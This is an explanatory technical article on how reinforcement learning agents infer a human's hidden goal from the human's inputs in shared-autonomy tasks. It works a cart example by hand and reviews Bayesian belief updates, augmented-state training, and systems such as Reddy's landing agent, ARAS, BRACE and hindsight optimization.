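# Inferring hidden human goals from human actions in reinforcement learning agents

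## A task whose goal only the human knows

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer normally decides what earns reward, and the agent can normally observe everything that affects it. In some tasks, though, success depends on something only a human knows. For example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick may have chosen one object on the table, but the software that helps move the arm has no access to that choice. The choice is a hidden goal, which the agent can learn only from what the person does.

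In an example small enough to work by hand, a cart starts in cell 4 of a line of cells numbered 1 to 7. The goal is either cell 1 or cell 7, chosen at random with equal probability at the start of each episode (one run of the task). Only the human knows which it is. At each step, the human presses a left or right button, and the agent then moves the cart one cell left or right. Each press points towards the goal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The episode ends in success if the cart reaches the goal and in failure if it reaches the other end.

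An agent that ignores the presses cannot succeed more than half the time. Let p be the probability that its cart finishes at the right end and q the probability that it finishes at the left. Nothing such an agent observes before the finish depends on the goal, so p and q are the same whichever end is the true one. Its chance of success is therefore ½p + ½q, which is at most ½ because p + q is at most 1. Longer training does not help, because the reward reveals the goal only at the end of an episode, and the next episode has a newly drawn goal.

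An agent that gets no information from the human can succeed even less often when there are more possible goals. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft at a randomly placed site that the human can see and the agent cannot. The agent landed successfully in 2.6% of episodes when paired with a simulated human who never used the controls. A simulated human who knew the site but was slow to change actions succeeded in 15% of episodes alone and 28.7% with the agent's help.

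### If the agent could see the goal

Suppose the goal is cell 7 and the agent can observe this. The task is then a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice when the agent can see the full state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines such a process by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). For the cart, the states are the seven cells and the actions are left and right. Every move works as intended, and the reward is 1 for the move that enters cell 7 and 0 for any other. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the cart reached its current cell.

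A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and "always go right" is the best one here. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, with a discount factor γ shrinking rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 1 from cell 6, 0.9 from cell 5 and 0.81 from cell 4. The best achievable values, V\*, satisfy Bellman's equation:

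V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V\*(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example very similar to the cart, a line of five cells in which the episode stops at either end. With γ = 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value. With γ = 1, a step in the wrong direction carries no penalty because the agent can turn round later, so the values no longer favour either direction.

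If the goal is at cell 1 instead, the cells and moves stay the same, but the best action flips in every cell. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes the general problem as a collection of Markov decision processes over the same states, one for each possible goal. In each episode, the agent acts in one of these processes without being told which.

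### With the goal hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers the case where the agent cannot see the whole state. It adds a set of possible observations and a function giving the probability of each. For the cart, a state now consists of a cell and a goal. The agent sees the cell but not the goal. It also observes a press, which is "right" with probability 0.8 if the goal is cell 7 and 0.2 if the goal is cell 1.

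Reddy and colleagues describe the same construction for shared control in general. They treat the human's way of choosing actions as the observation function, so each action is a noisy observation of the goal. The agent's assumption about how the human chooses actions is its human model. For the cart, this model is the single number 0.8, which happens to be correct. In a real system, the designer has to assume the model or estimate it from data, and any error in it affects everything the agent infers.

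One press is weak evidence, so the agent should also use earlier ones. Kaelbling and colleagues use a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything observed so far. Unlike the full history, the belief doesn't grow with every step. If the agent computes it correctly, nothing else in the history would add information about the present state. The cart's position is visible, so the belief can be written as one number b, the probability that the goal is cell 7, which starts at 0.5.

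Bayes' rule gives the revision. For each goal, the agent multiplies the old probability by the probability of the observed press under that goal, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the human's first press is "right":

- cell 7: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- cell 1: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- new b = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8

A second "right" takes b to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. A "left" instead of the second "right" would have returned b to 0.5, because the two presses cancel. Fern and colleagues used this update in 2014 with a full model of the human's behaviour in place of the 0.8. Fu, Xu and colleagues still use the same update in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) to help people steer a robot arm.

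The agent keeps a probability instead of just acting on the likelier end because beliefs of 0.8 and 0.94 favour the same end but do not justify the same risks. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a problem very close to the cart. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Opening a door at random gives −45 on average, so it is better to listen. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the probability of hearing correctly is only 0.65, the required difference rises to five.

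The cart incurs no direct penalty for collecting presses, but waiting for them delays success. Moving from cell 4 to cell 5 and back collects two more presses and, at γ = 0.9, reduces the value of eventual success by about a fifth. A POMDP makes no formal distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, and the same action often does both. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies this to people, with an agent that takes turns with a human in a shared space and tries to influence the human into revealing a goal.

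### Goal, reward function or next action

So far the agent has had to work out which of two ends the human wants. This is the easiest version of the problem because someone has already listed the possible goals, but the agent can only infer the right goal if it is on the list. If the human wanted the cart to stop in cell 6, most of the early presses would still be "right", and an agent with only the two ends on its list would grow steadily more confident that the goal was cell 7. Fu and colleagues make the same point about robot arms in kitchens, where nobody can list in advance everything a person might want to do. Their system has a large language model propose new candidate goals as the scene changes, and in a study with 12 participants it reduced the time people spent steering.

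A reward function contains more than a goal does. It assigns a number to every action in every state, so it also determines how much delay matters, whether the cart should avoid some cell along the way, and how bad it is to reach the wrong end. The penalty for reaching the wrong end can change behaviour even when the belief stays the same. At b = 0.8, an agent that scores 0 for failure might reasonably head right, while one facing the tiger's −100 should wait for more presses. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) notes that IRL usually requires data in which someone has already identified which parts are observations and which are actions, which limits where it applies. The paper's own method is designed to infer the other party's policy instead. A policy predicts what someone will do, which is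 useful as a human model but does not by itself reveal what they are trying to achieve.

The agent may also need to learn only the right next action. A table that pairs each cell and press with a move would be enough to drive the cart, and it need not represent a goal or a reward. Many reward functions lead to the same move (adding a small penalty for every step leaves "go right" the best policy when the goal is cell 7), so the agent has less to learn if it learns only the move. It also has less to carry over to a new task. According to Fu and colleagues, methods that correct individual actions improve how a person executes each one, but they do not plan across a sequence of subtasks and may struggle with tasks outside their training data.

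In classical IRL, the agent observes an expert who acts alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, point out that when the agent also acts, the human has a reason to choose actions for their effect on the agent as well as for their direct effect on the task. The cart is an extreme case, since a press affects the task only through the agent's response.

Another difference, as Reddy and colleagues observe, is that IRL generally needs the human only during training, whereas an agent that shares control over a hidden goal needs the human's input every time it runs. Recordings of a thousand past cart episodes would let the agent estimate that presses are correct 80% of the time, but not where the goal is today.

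### Safety filters, and where the approaches part

Inferring the goal takes time and can go wrong, and some mistakes can't be undone. When Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play the landing game, human and agent together succeeded significantly more often than the agent alone, but they also crashed significantly more often. Designers therefore often add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces those that could lead to failure. The filter can ignore the goal if the danger is the same whatever the human wants, as with a wall. But in the cart task, moving right from cell 6 succeeds under one goal and fails under the other, so a filter that blocked every possibly fatal move would stop the cart from ever reaching its goal.

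The simplest way to build the agent is to add the human's actions to its observations and let it learn what they mean through ordinary training. If the designer has a list of possible goals and a model of the human, the agent can keep a belief over the list, as above. Without a list, the designer can try to recover a reward function by IRL. An assistance game treats the human as a partner. Both parties share one reward function, which only the human knows, and a solution specifies how both should act. In such games the human's actions are often pedagogic, meaning chosen partly to inform the agent, and the agent interprets them pragmatically, as actions chosen partly for that purpose. Other work avoids goal inference, for example by having the agent try to increase the human's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later.

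These approaches make different assumptions about whether the human's behaviour is enough to identify the goal. In the cart task, enough presses would identify it, because each press is independent and slightly informative. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a block-building task where behaviour is not enough. If the agent assumes the human is an expert working alone, and starts with more than two-thirds probability on the wrong shape, it builds the wrong shape whatever the human does.

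Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the agent's best actions under a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, even when the outcome of every move is certain. Computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the problem. The algorithms' guaranteed reward approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would have achieved, and the researchers proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

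The remaining dispute is whether a safety filter should use the agent's belief. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) uses filters that do, on the grounds that safety around other people depends on how well the agent can infer their behaviour as well as on physical distances. Such a filter could let the cart into cell 7 after three "right" presses and no "left" ones, when there is still a 1 in 65 chance that the goal is at the other end.

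## Adding the human's actions to what the agent observes

If the designer adds the human's action to the agent's observations and rewards success, the agent can learn through reinforcement learning what the action implies about the human's goal. The designer doesn't have to list the possible goals or write a model of the human.

To see why this can work, suppose the cart agent observes its cell and the human's first press. It uses Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, the agent shifts the estimate towards

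r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it just received and s′ is the state it reached. Moving right from cell 6 succeeds in four episodes out of five when the first press was "right", and in one out of five when it was "left", so the two estimates settle near 0.8 and 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the same two numbers. The agent never applies the rule, but averaging over all the training episodes that began with the same press has the same effect.

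This kind of training also works with people who behave strangely, as long as they do so consistently. If the human had mixed up the buttons and pressed away from the goal 80% of the time, the two estimates would be reversed, and the agent would learn to head in the opposite direction from the one the human pressed. An agent that assumed presses were 80% accurate would grow confident in the wrong goal.

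Neural networks can infer goals in the same indirect way. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) trained a helper that could open a shortcut in a wall for another program on its way to one of four goals. The helper was rewarded when the other program succeeded and penalized for acting, but it was never told the goals. Before deciding, it saw the first four steps of four earlier episodes, which its network compressed into two numbers. After training, those numbers fell into clusters that matched the goals. The helper's average return rose from −4.82 without this information to −4.66 with it. A helper that knew the true goal scored −4.48, so the inference captured about half of the possible gain. The task was easier than the cart in one way, because each program always had the same goal and the helper could infer it from past episodes.

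### How much of the past to include

An augmented state is the agent's ordinary observation plus something that carries information about the goal. In the cart task, what the designer adds matters a lot.

An agent that sees only the cart's position succeeds half the time. One that commits to the direction of the first press succeeds with probability 0.8. A third agent tracks the lead d, the number of "right" presses minus the number of "left" presses, and commits to a direction once it is two presses ahead.

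To find how often the third agent succeeds, suppose the human has pressed "right" m times and "left" n times. The presses are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

P(presses | cell 7) / P(presses | cell 1) = (0.8ᵐ × 0.2ⁿ) / (0.2ᵐ × 0.8ⁿ) = 4^(m − n) = 4^d

The two goals start out equally likely, so this ratio is also the odds that the goal is cell 7. A lead of one gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. A lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1, so the third agent succeeds with probability 16/17, about 0.94. The odds depend only on the lead, regardless of the order or total number of presses, so two presses in the same direction are as informative as 20 presses that split 11 to 9.

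The agent has to move the cart while it waits for a clear lead. If it moves one cell in the direction of each press until it commits, it finishes in 3.94 moves on average. The table gives each rule's success rate and its value at the start when γ = 0.9. For comparison, an agent that could see the goal would get a value of 0.81.

| Rule | Success | Average moves | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
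| Ignore the presses and head for one end | 0.50 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Commit to the first press | 0.80 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Commit at a lead of two | 0.94 | 3.94 | 0.70 |
| Obey every press to the end | 0.98 | 4.85 | 0.68 |

Adding only the latest press is generally not enough. Suppose the cart is in cell 5 and the latest press is "left". If the presses so far were "right, left", the lead is zero and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. If they were "right, right, right, left", the lead is two and the goal is cell 7 with probability 0.94. (The cart can be in cell 5 in both cases, if in the second the agent moved right, left and right.) An agent that sees only the cell and the latest press cannot tell these cases apart, though the next press is "right" with probability 0.5 in the first and 0.76 in the second. Earlier presses would improve the agent's predictions, so the augmented state is not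 Markov. If the agent saw the cell and the lead instead, earlier presses would add nothing to its predictions.

The rule of obeying every press is an exception. An agent that follows it needs only the latest press and still succeeds with probability 64/65. The cart moves one cell per press, so its distance from cell 4 always equals the lead, and the agent doesn't have to remember earlier presses. This no longer works once the agent overrides some of the presses, because the cart's position then stops matching the count.

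### The landing game and the drone

Reddy and colleagues applied the idea in 2018 to tasks too large for a table of states. The agent in their landing game received eight numbers describing the spacecraft's position, velocity, angle, rate of turn and contact with the ground. The designer added a second vector, u, to these numbers. In most of the experiments, u was the human's raw control input, one of six combinations of steering thruster and main engine. When the designer had both a list of possible goals and a model of the human, u was the most likely goal according to Bayes' rule. When the designer had only the list of goals, u was a second network's prediction of the goal from the sequence of inputs so far.

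The reward has two parts. One is a formula that applies to any human, such as a penalty for speed and tilt. The other depends on the goal and comes at the end of the episode, as a large bonus for landing at the intended site or a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds. A small neural network learns the Q-values from the joined observation. It updates only between episodes because updating mid-flight can make the controls lag.

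An ordinary Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Reddy and colleagues expected this to backfire with people, who steer by watching what their inputs do and give worse inputs when the agent keeps ignoring them. Their agent therefore executes the action closest to the human's among those that are good enough. Let Q′ be the estimate for an action minus the lowest estimate for any action in that state, and let a\* be the best action. An action a is good enough if

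Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s, a\*)

where the designer sets α between 0 and 1. Suppose four actions have Q′ values of 10, 8, 3 and 0. With α = 0.3 the bar is 7, so the agent lets the human have either of the first two actions and replaces the others. With α = 0 it always takes the best action, and with α = 1 it always does what the human asked. It learns from the action it executed, not from the one the human suggested.

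In simulation, this agent nearly doubled the success rate of the slow-reacting simulated human and cut crashes from 75% to 18.6%. It raised the success rate of a simulated human who sometimes chose the wrong action from 15% to 24%. Even with the agent's help, both succeeded far less often than a simulated human without these handicaps, who flew alone and succeeded in 72% of episodes. So the agent became good at avoiding crashes but was much less good at landing in the right place.

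It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from inference. Reddy and colleagues trained one agent with a simulated human who never touched the controls, so it couldn't learn what any input meant. When it was later paired with the slow human, it landed successfully in 29% of episodes, compared with 31% for an agent trained with that human. General flying skill and the rule of staying close to the human's input seem to explain nearly all the benefit. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) provides similar evidence, since its agent improved people's landings with no explicit or implicit knowledge of their goal.

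The results were very different for a third simulated human, who fired only the side thruster facing the landing site and made no attempt to fly. An agent trained with this human landed successfully in 46% of episodes, while the agent trained without input managed 2%. Here the agent must have learned to read direction from the thruster. (In the main comparison this pairing reached only 6%, so the figure evidently depends a good deal on the training set-up.)

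Twelve people then played the landing game for 30 episodes with the agent and 30 without. Reddy and colleagues made the spacecraft's legs tougher, because people found the standard game too hard, and set α to 0.6. Every participant succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the agent than alone, though the paper shows the success rates only in a bar chart.

Four people also flew a real drone. In each 30-second episode, they had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The agent knew where the pad was but not which object the camera had to point at. As a group, the four people did significantly better with the agent than alone over 20 episodes, though Reddy and colleagues call evidence from four people "mainly anecdotal".

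The drone study is weak evidence for learned inference for another reason. The researchers set α to 1 whenever the human pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the human had full control while pressing keys and the agent took over when the human stopped. This seems a very sensible way to divide the work, but it lets the agent succeed without ever working out which object the human has in mind, as long as it leaves the camera angle alone once the human lets go.

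### Adding an inferred goal or a full belief

Reddy and colleagues found that, with the slow simulated human, agents given an explicitly inferred goal outperformed agents given the latest raw input, and Bayesian inference did best. They concluded that designers should use a list of goals and a roughly correct human model when these are available. The result fits the cart example, where the lead summarises all the presses and the latest press does not. Surprisingly, agents without memory did better in their tasks than agents that could remember past inputs. Perhaps the spacecraft's motion already reflected some of what the human had been doing, as the cart's position can.

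Later systems kept deep reinforcement learning but used a separate component to infer the human's goal. *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input into High-dimensional Control Space* (Rabiee, Ghafoori and colleagues, 2025) describes ARAS, a system for people who can give only very limited commands. The human can signal left, right or neither, and the agent chooses among seven actions, including moving forward, grasping and releasing. At each step, ARAS applies Bayes' rule to the last four steps of movement and input to find the most likely target, which can be an object or a bin. If that target's probability is at least 0.8, ARAS edits the camera image so that only the target and the gripper stand out. Otherwise, it leaves out all information about goals and mostly follows the human's input. The edited images and recent inputs then go to a Q-learning network.

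In simulation, ARAS completed 99.8% of tasks in which the goal stayed fixed, while a network given the raw images and inputs completed 88.4%. When the simulated human changed goals both before and after picking up the object, ARAS completed 97.8% and the raw network 95.8%. The explicit goal estimate therefore added only two percentage points when goals changed, because the raw network, oddly, did better than it had with fixed goals.

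Rabiee and colleagues also tested ARAS on a real robot arm with 23 healthy participants, who moved cups into bins. They completed 92.9% of tasks with ARAS and 86.5% with full manual control, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The improvements in speed and number of key presses were clearer. In a third condition, a hidden human operator controlled the arm, which appeared fully autonomous to participants, and completed 95.6% of tasks. Participants did not try the raw network, so the study doesn't show whether the inferred goal helped them.

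Apart from the check against 0.8, ARAS uses only the most likely goal from its belief. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) gives the network all the probabilities. A simulated human and an agent share a maze with nine subtasks, and one of them must complete each subtask. The agent tries to work out which subtask the human is heading for so that it can do a different one. It sees the human's position but not the human's actions.

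In the human model, the human usually moves the best way towards the current subtask at each step, and after finishing it chooses the next one partly sensibly and partly at random. The augmented state has 22 numbers: four coordinates, nine flags for finished subtasks and nine probabilities. Lin and colleagues prove that this state is Markov. Given the present state and the agent's action, the human model gives the probability of each next position, the new positions determine the flags, and Bayes' rule determines the new probabilities. The cart's lead works for the same reason, because it is another way of writing the belief.

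The agent trained on this state scored 775.2 on average, while an agent that treated the most likely subtask as certain scored 763.1. When Lin and colleagues told the first agent the human's true subtask at every step, it scored 776.1, and when they replaced its belief with equal probabilities throughout, it scored 773.4. Knowing the true subtask therefore added only 2.7 points over equal probabilities, little more than the 2-point penalty for a single step. The gain was probably small because success required every subtask to be finished, regardless of which one the human intended to do. The experiment shows that training on beliefs produces a good policy, but it's a poor test of whether inference is worth the effort.

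### Training the inference and the policy together

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, also use the full belief, in a system called BRACE. It blends the human's action with one from an expert policy:

executed action = (1 − k) × human's action + k × expert's action

The policy chooses the assistance level k from the belief, the physical state and the nearby obstacles. The belief comes from a noisily rational human model, in which an input's probability falls exponentially as it departs from the best direction and speed for a goal. Farhadi and colleagues fitted this model to 1,968 recorded cursor paths. On held-out paths, it identified the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% after half.

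The BRACE paper argues against stopping once the belief about the human's goal has been fitted to recorded paths, because such a belief can be accurate on average and still lead the policy to help at the wrong moments, for example by backing off in a narrow gap. BRACE therefore uses the reward for the whole task to adjust the inference as well as the policy. In the paper's tests, the system succeeded in 81.5% of episodes when the belief stayed fixed after the initial fitting, 90.7% when it was trained jointly with the policy from scratch, and 94.9% when it was fitted first and then trained jointly.

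Farhadi and colleagues also offer a proof, which is a good argument for giving the policy the full belief over goals instead of only the most likely goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely, the ideal level of assistance is 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. Acting on a single guess gives a loss of 0 half the time and 0.36 the other half, or 0.18 on average. Choosing 0.5 gives a loss of 0.09 in both cases. The advantage is proportional to the square of the difference between the ideal levels. But a policy can use the full belief while the inference stays fixed, so only the experiments support joint training.

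The benefit of joint training may shrink as the human model improves, because a correctly computed belief already contains everything in the history that bears on the goal, and reshaping it cannot add information. The large gain in BRACE suggests that the fixed belief was inaccurate or that the policy had not learned to use it well. Joint training may also make the belief less useful for other purposes. After the system adjusts its probabilities to earn reward, a goal assigned 0.9 may not have a 90% chance of being the true one, which would matter if a safety filter also relied on those probabilities. BRACE limits this problem by continuing to reward the system for assigning high probability to the true goal.

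Twelve people tried BRACE in a cursor task with obstacles and several targets, using a game controller. They succeeded in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 89.8% with an agent modelled on Reddy's, 86.8% when they set the assistance level themselves, and 72.1% without help. BRACE gave little help at first (k averaged 0.28) and more as the goal became clear (0.74). In a simulated task with a robot arm and three similar bins, BRACE succeeded in 86% of episodes and the Reddy-style agent in 74%.

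The cursor study is the best evidence covered so far from real people that an explicit belief beats raw input, but it leaves two doubts. First, the participants never tried a version with a fixed belief, so the study can't separate the effect of joint training from the rest of the design. Second, the expert policy, which Farhadi and colleagues describe as an oracle, may have had access to the target. The full-strength expert succeeded in 100% of episodes by itself, which would be impossible without access to the target, unless reaching any target counted as success. If the expert did have access, some of the advantage may have come from that rather than from inference.

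### Where the reward comes from, and whose behaviour the agent learns

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and rewarding success requires access to the goal. In these systems, the training process has access to the goal, but the agent can't observe it when acting.

| Work | Added to the observation | Training reward | Humans in training | Real people in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Raw input, or likeliest goal | Landing as intended; safe flying | Simulated, or none at first and then real | 12 (game), 4 (drone) |
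| Rabiee and colleagues | Likeliest goal and recent inputs | Finishing the task; approaching the inferred goal; matching the input | Simulated | 23 |
| Lin and colleagues | Full belief | Finishing subtasks, whoever does them | Simulated | None |
| Farhadi and colleagues | Full belief | Progress; avoiding collisions; probability given to the true goal | Simulated, plus recorded cursor paths | 12 |

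A simulator can check automatically whether the agent achieved the human's goal, because the goal is set in the simulation. With real people, someone has to report whether it did. In the drone study, an experimenter pressed a button after each flight to record whether the camera was pointing at the right object. A system in daily use could ask the human to do the same, but this would add a step to every task. ARAS receives part of its reward for approaching the goal it has inferred. If the inference is wrong, this part of the reward reinforces the mistake, and only the reward for completing the task corrects it.

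A single verdict per episode gives the agent very little information. It would be enough for the cart. If the agent followed the first press in 11 episodes, there is a 0.99 probability that it would succeed in most of them, and those successes would be good evidence that presses point towards the goal. Larger tasks need far more episodes. Reddy and colleagues trained their simulated pairs for between 236 and 800 episodes and called the need for data a major weakness of the method. ARAS trained for 50,000 episodes, which would take a person more than 400 hours at half a minute each.

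Designers have found ways to reduce the burden. Reddy and colleagues first trained their agent without a human and then refined it on data from each participant. Keurulainen and colleagues first trained their helper to predict the other program's next action from recordings, which requires no reward and no knowledge of the goal. This raised its average return from −4.66 to −4.59, as much as training it to predict the goals themselves did. *Assistron* (2026) combines an existing vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and instructions into robot movements, with Bayesian inference from joystick input and speech. People using it to rearrange objects had to give input 56.5% of the time.

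The most common solution is to train the agent with simulated humans, so it learns what the simulation's actions mean. Rabiee and colleagues assumed that a person's inputs always match what the person intends. Farhadi and colleagues took more care, basing their simulated human's errors on 798 cursor paths that 23 people had steered using brain signals. ARAS and BRACE both worked with real people after this kind of training, but the participants were following instructions in short laboratory tasks. All the participants in the ARAS study were also healthy, although its intended users are people with severe paralysis.

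Problems are most likely when a new person uses the controls differently. Reddy and colleagues tested this by pairing agents with humans they had not trained with. Agents trained with the slow human or the error-prone human did equally well with either, because both humans were trying to fly. With the human who only signalled direction, the agent trained with that human landed successfully in 46% of episodes. The agent trained with the error-prone human did so in 10%, and the agent trained with the slow human never did.

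More careful inference can make such a mismatch worse. Suppose a cart agent trained with people who press towards the goal is paired with someone who presses away from it 80% of the time. If the agent acts on the first press, it succeeds in 20% of episodes. If it waits until one direction leads by two presses, it succeeds in 1 in 17. The extra presses make it more certain of a wrong conclusion, and it can't correct the error without further training or some other sign that it has misunderstood.

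Unfamiliar goals are a separate problem. In their 2026 study with a robot arm, Fu and colleagues compared their system with CASPER, which could not add new skills. When people wanted something that CASPER's skills did not cover, it still took time to infer their goal but could not help them reach it.

Even a familiar person may start to behave differently once the agent is helping. People flying the drone alone gave input at a steady rate, but with the agent they turned the camera first and then stopped using the controls. How much someone defers probably depends on whether they can tell what the agent has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm moving in a direction that could lead to either a tissue or a cup. The agent may be confident that the human wants the tissue, but the human can't see this and doesn't know whether to keep steering. The proposed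 remedy is a less direct path that clearly leads to only one of them.

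## Keeping a probability for each possible goal

An agent with an explicit belief keeps a list of possible goals with a probability for each. People can inspect these probabilities to see which goal the agent has inferred, which is harder with an agent trained on raw inputs. The agent can also use them to detect when it is unsure. The designer has to supply the list of goals and a model of the human, but can correct that model without retraining the agent.

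*High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2024) plots an agent's belief about a human's goal step by step. The agent and a simulated human shared a maze with five subtasks, and the agent tried to avoid duplicating the human's work. At first the belief favoured subtasks 1 and 2, which both fitted the human's early moves. After finishing subtask 2, the human headed for subtask 5 instead of subtask 1, which was closer. The plot shows the probability shifting to subtask 5, which explains why the agent then turned to subtask 1.

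Correcting the human model can be as simple as changing one number. If the cart's human turns out to press away from the goal 80% of the time, the designer changes the probability of pressing towards it from 0.8 to 0.2. The agent can also make such corrections. Fern and colleagues started with a noisily rational human model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(K × Q). Q is the action's value for the goal in question, and a larger K means a more reliable human. After each episode, their agent adjusted the model towards what the person had done. The agent could help from the first episode and still learn the person's habits, such as a preference for one of two equally short routes.

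When the agent's belief is spread evenly over the goals, the agent can tell that it doesn't know which goal the human has. In the maze used by Lin and colleagues, the simulated human chose the best move with probability q and otherwise picked one of four moves at random. If q is zero, every move is equally likely under every goal, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged. When q was lowered from 0.8 to 0.4, the agent's results fell towards those of an agent that ignored the human. The belief reflects only the uncertainty that the model allows for, so an even spread does not help when the true goal is missing from the list.

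### The hidden-goal Markov decision process

Fern and colleagues call the general problem a hidden-goal Markov decision process. It differs from an ordinary Markov decision process in four ways:

- there is a finite set of possible goals, and the transition probabilities and rewards can depend on the goal
- the human and the agent have separate sets of actions, and the agent's usually includes doing nothing
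- the human's policy, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each human action for each state and goal
- each episode begins with a state and a goal drawn from known starting probabilities

The human has one goal throughout an episode, and the human and the agent take turns acting. The agent sees everything except the goal, and tries to maximise the total reward from the human's point of view. The human's policy need not be good. It depends only on the state and the goal, so the human never acts to inform the agent.

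Finding the best policy is intractable in general, so Fern and colleagues also define a restricted version, the helper action Markov decision process. Each human action has a matching helper action, such as opening the door the human is about to walk through. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it offers the right help just before the human acts. The human always accepts help with an action that suits the goal and can ignore any other offer without penalty.

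In this version, a short-sighted agent does well. It discards goals that the human's behaviour has ruled out, then offers help with the action that suits the goals with the largest total probability. Each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the goals suited by the offered action held at least half of it, the refusal rules them all out. If they held less than half, so do the goals suited by the action the human takes instead, because otherwise the agent would have offered help with that action, and only those goals remain.

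With eight equally likely goals, the agent can therefore make at most three wrong offers in an episode, however long the episode lasts. In general, a goal with starting probability p allows at most log₂(1/p) wrong offers. The average over goals is the entropy of the starting probabilities:

expected wrong offers ≤ Σ p(g) log₂(1/p(g)) ≤ log₂(number of goals)

For 226 possible folders on a computer, the upper limit is 7.8 wrong offers. No agent could do much better in the worst case, because in some tasks every policy makes at least ½ log₂(number of goals) wrong offers on average.

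The guarantee holds only if wrong offers are harmless and the human never acts against the goal. Neither is true in the cart task. Moving the wrong way wastes time, and the human's first press goes against the true goal in a fifth of episodes, so an agent that discarded goals after one contrary press would rule out the true goal in those episodes.

### Acting on the average over goals

When wrong actions do have a cost, the agent can work out how good each action would be under each goal, then weight these values by the belief:

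score(a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(s, a)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible with g known. The rule therefore treats all uncertainty as if it will end after the current step. Fern and colleagues used it in 2014, and POMDP researchers had proposed it earlier under the name QMDP.

Suppose the cart is in cell 4, the probability that the goal is cell 7 is 0.8, and the agent wants to finish in as few steps as possible. If the cart moves right, it needs three steps in total when the goal is cell 7 and five when it is cell 1, because it would have to turn back. The average, weighted by probability, is 3.4 steps. Moving left averages 4.6 and standing still for one step averages 4, so under the rule the cart moves right.

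The rule is most useful when one action suits several goals. Suppose the line of cells is the top of a T, and the cart starts three cells down the stem. Going up is best for both goals, so the agent can do it without knowing which one the human has. The human presses "up" on the stem for either goal, so the agent can't infer the goal from those presses. An agent that waits until it is 90% sure of the goal gives no help until the human has steered to the junction.

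Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, call that second approach predict-then-act, and argue that it withholds help when people need it most. Their alternative, hindsight optimization, is the average-value rule written in terms of costs. If C(π, g) is the expected cost of policy π when the goal is g, the exact problem and the approximation are:

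- exact: min over π of Σ b(g) C(π, g)
- approximate: Σ b(g) × (min over π of C(π, g))

The exact version has to find one policy for all the goals, while the approximation allows a different policy for each goal, as if the agent could choose with hindsight. The approximation therefore never overestimates the cost. It is also much easier to compute, and Javdani and colleagues ran it 50 times a second on a robot arm.

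Their agent updates its belief from the human's joystick input and ignores the arm's movement. Otherwise, it would count moving towards a likely goal as new evidence for that goal, and would become certain of the goal because of its own actions.

In the main experiment, 23 people used a joystick to line up a fork with one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. With hindsight optimization, they succeeded more often and finished faster than with predict-then-act or with no help. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never switched modes. Predict-then-act gave no help 69% of the time because its confidence was below the threshold, which it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach. By then people had already done the hardest part, turning the fork downwards, which was the same for all three bites.

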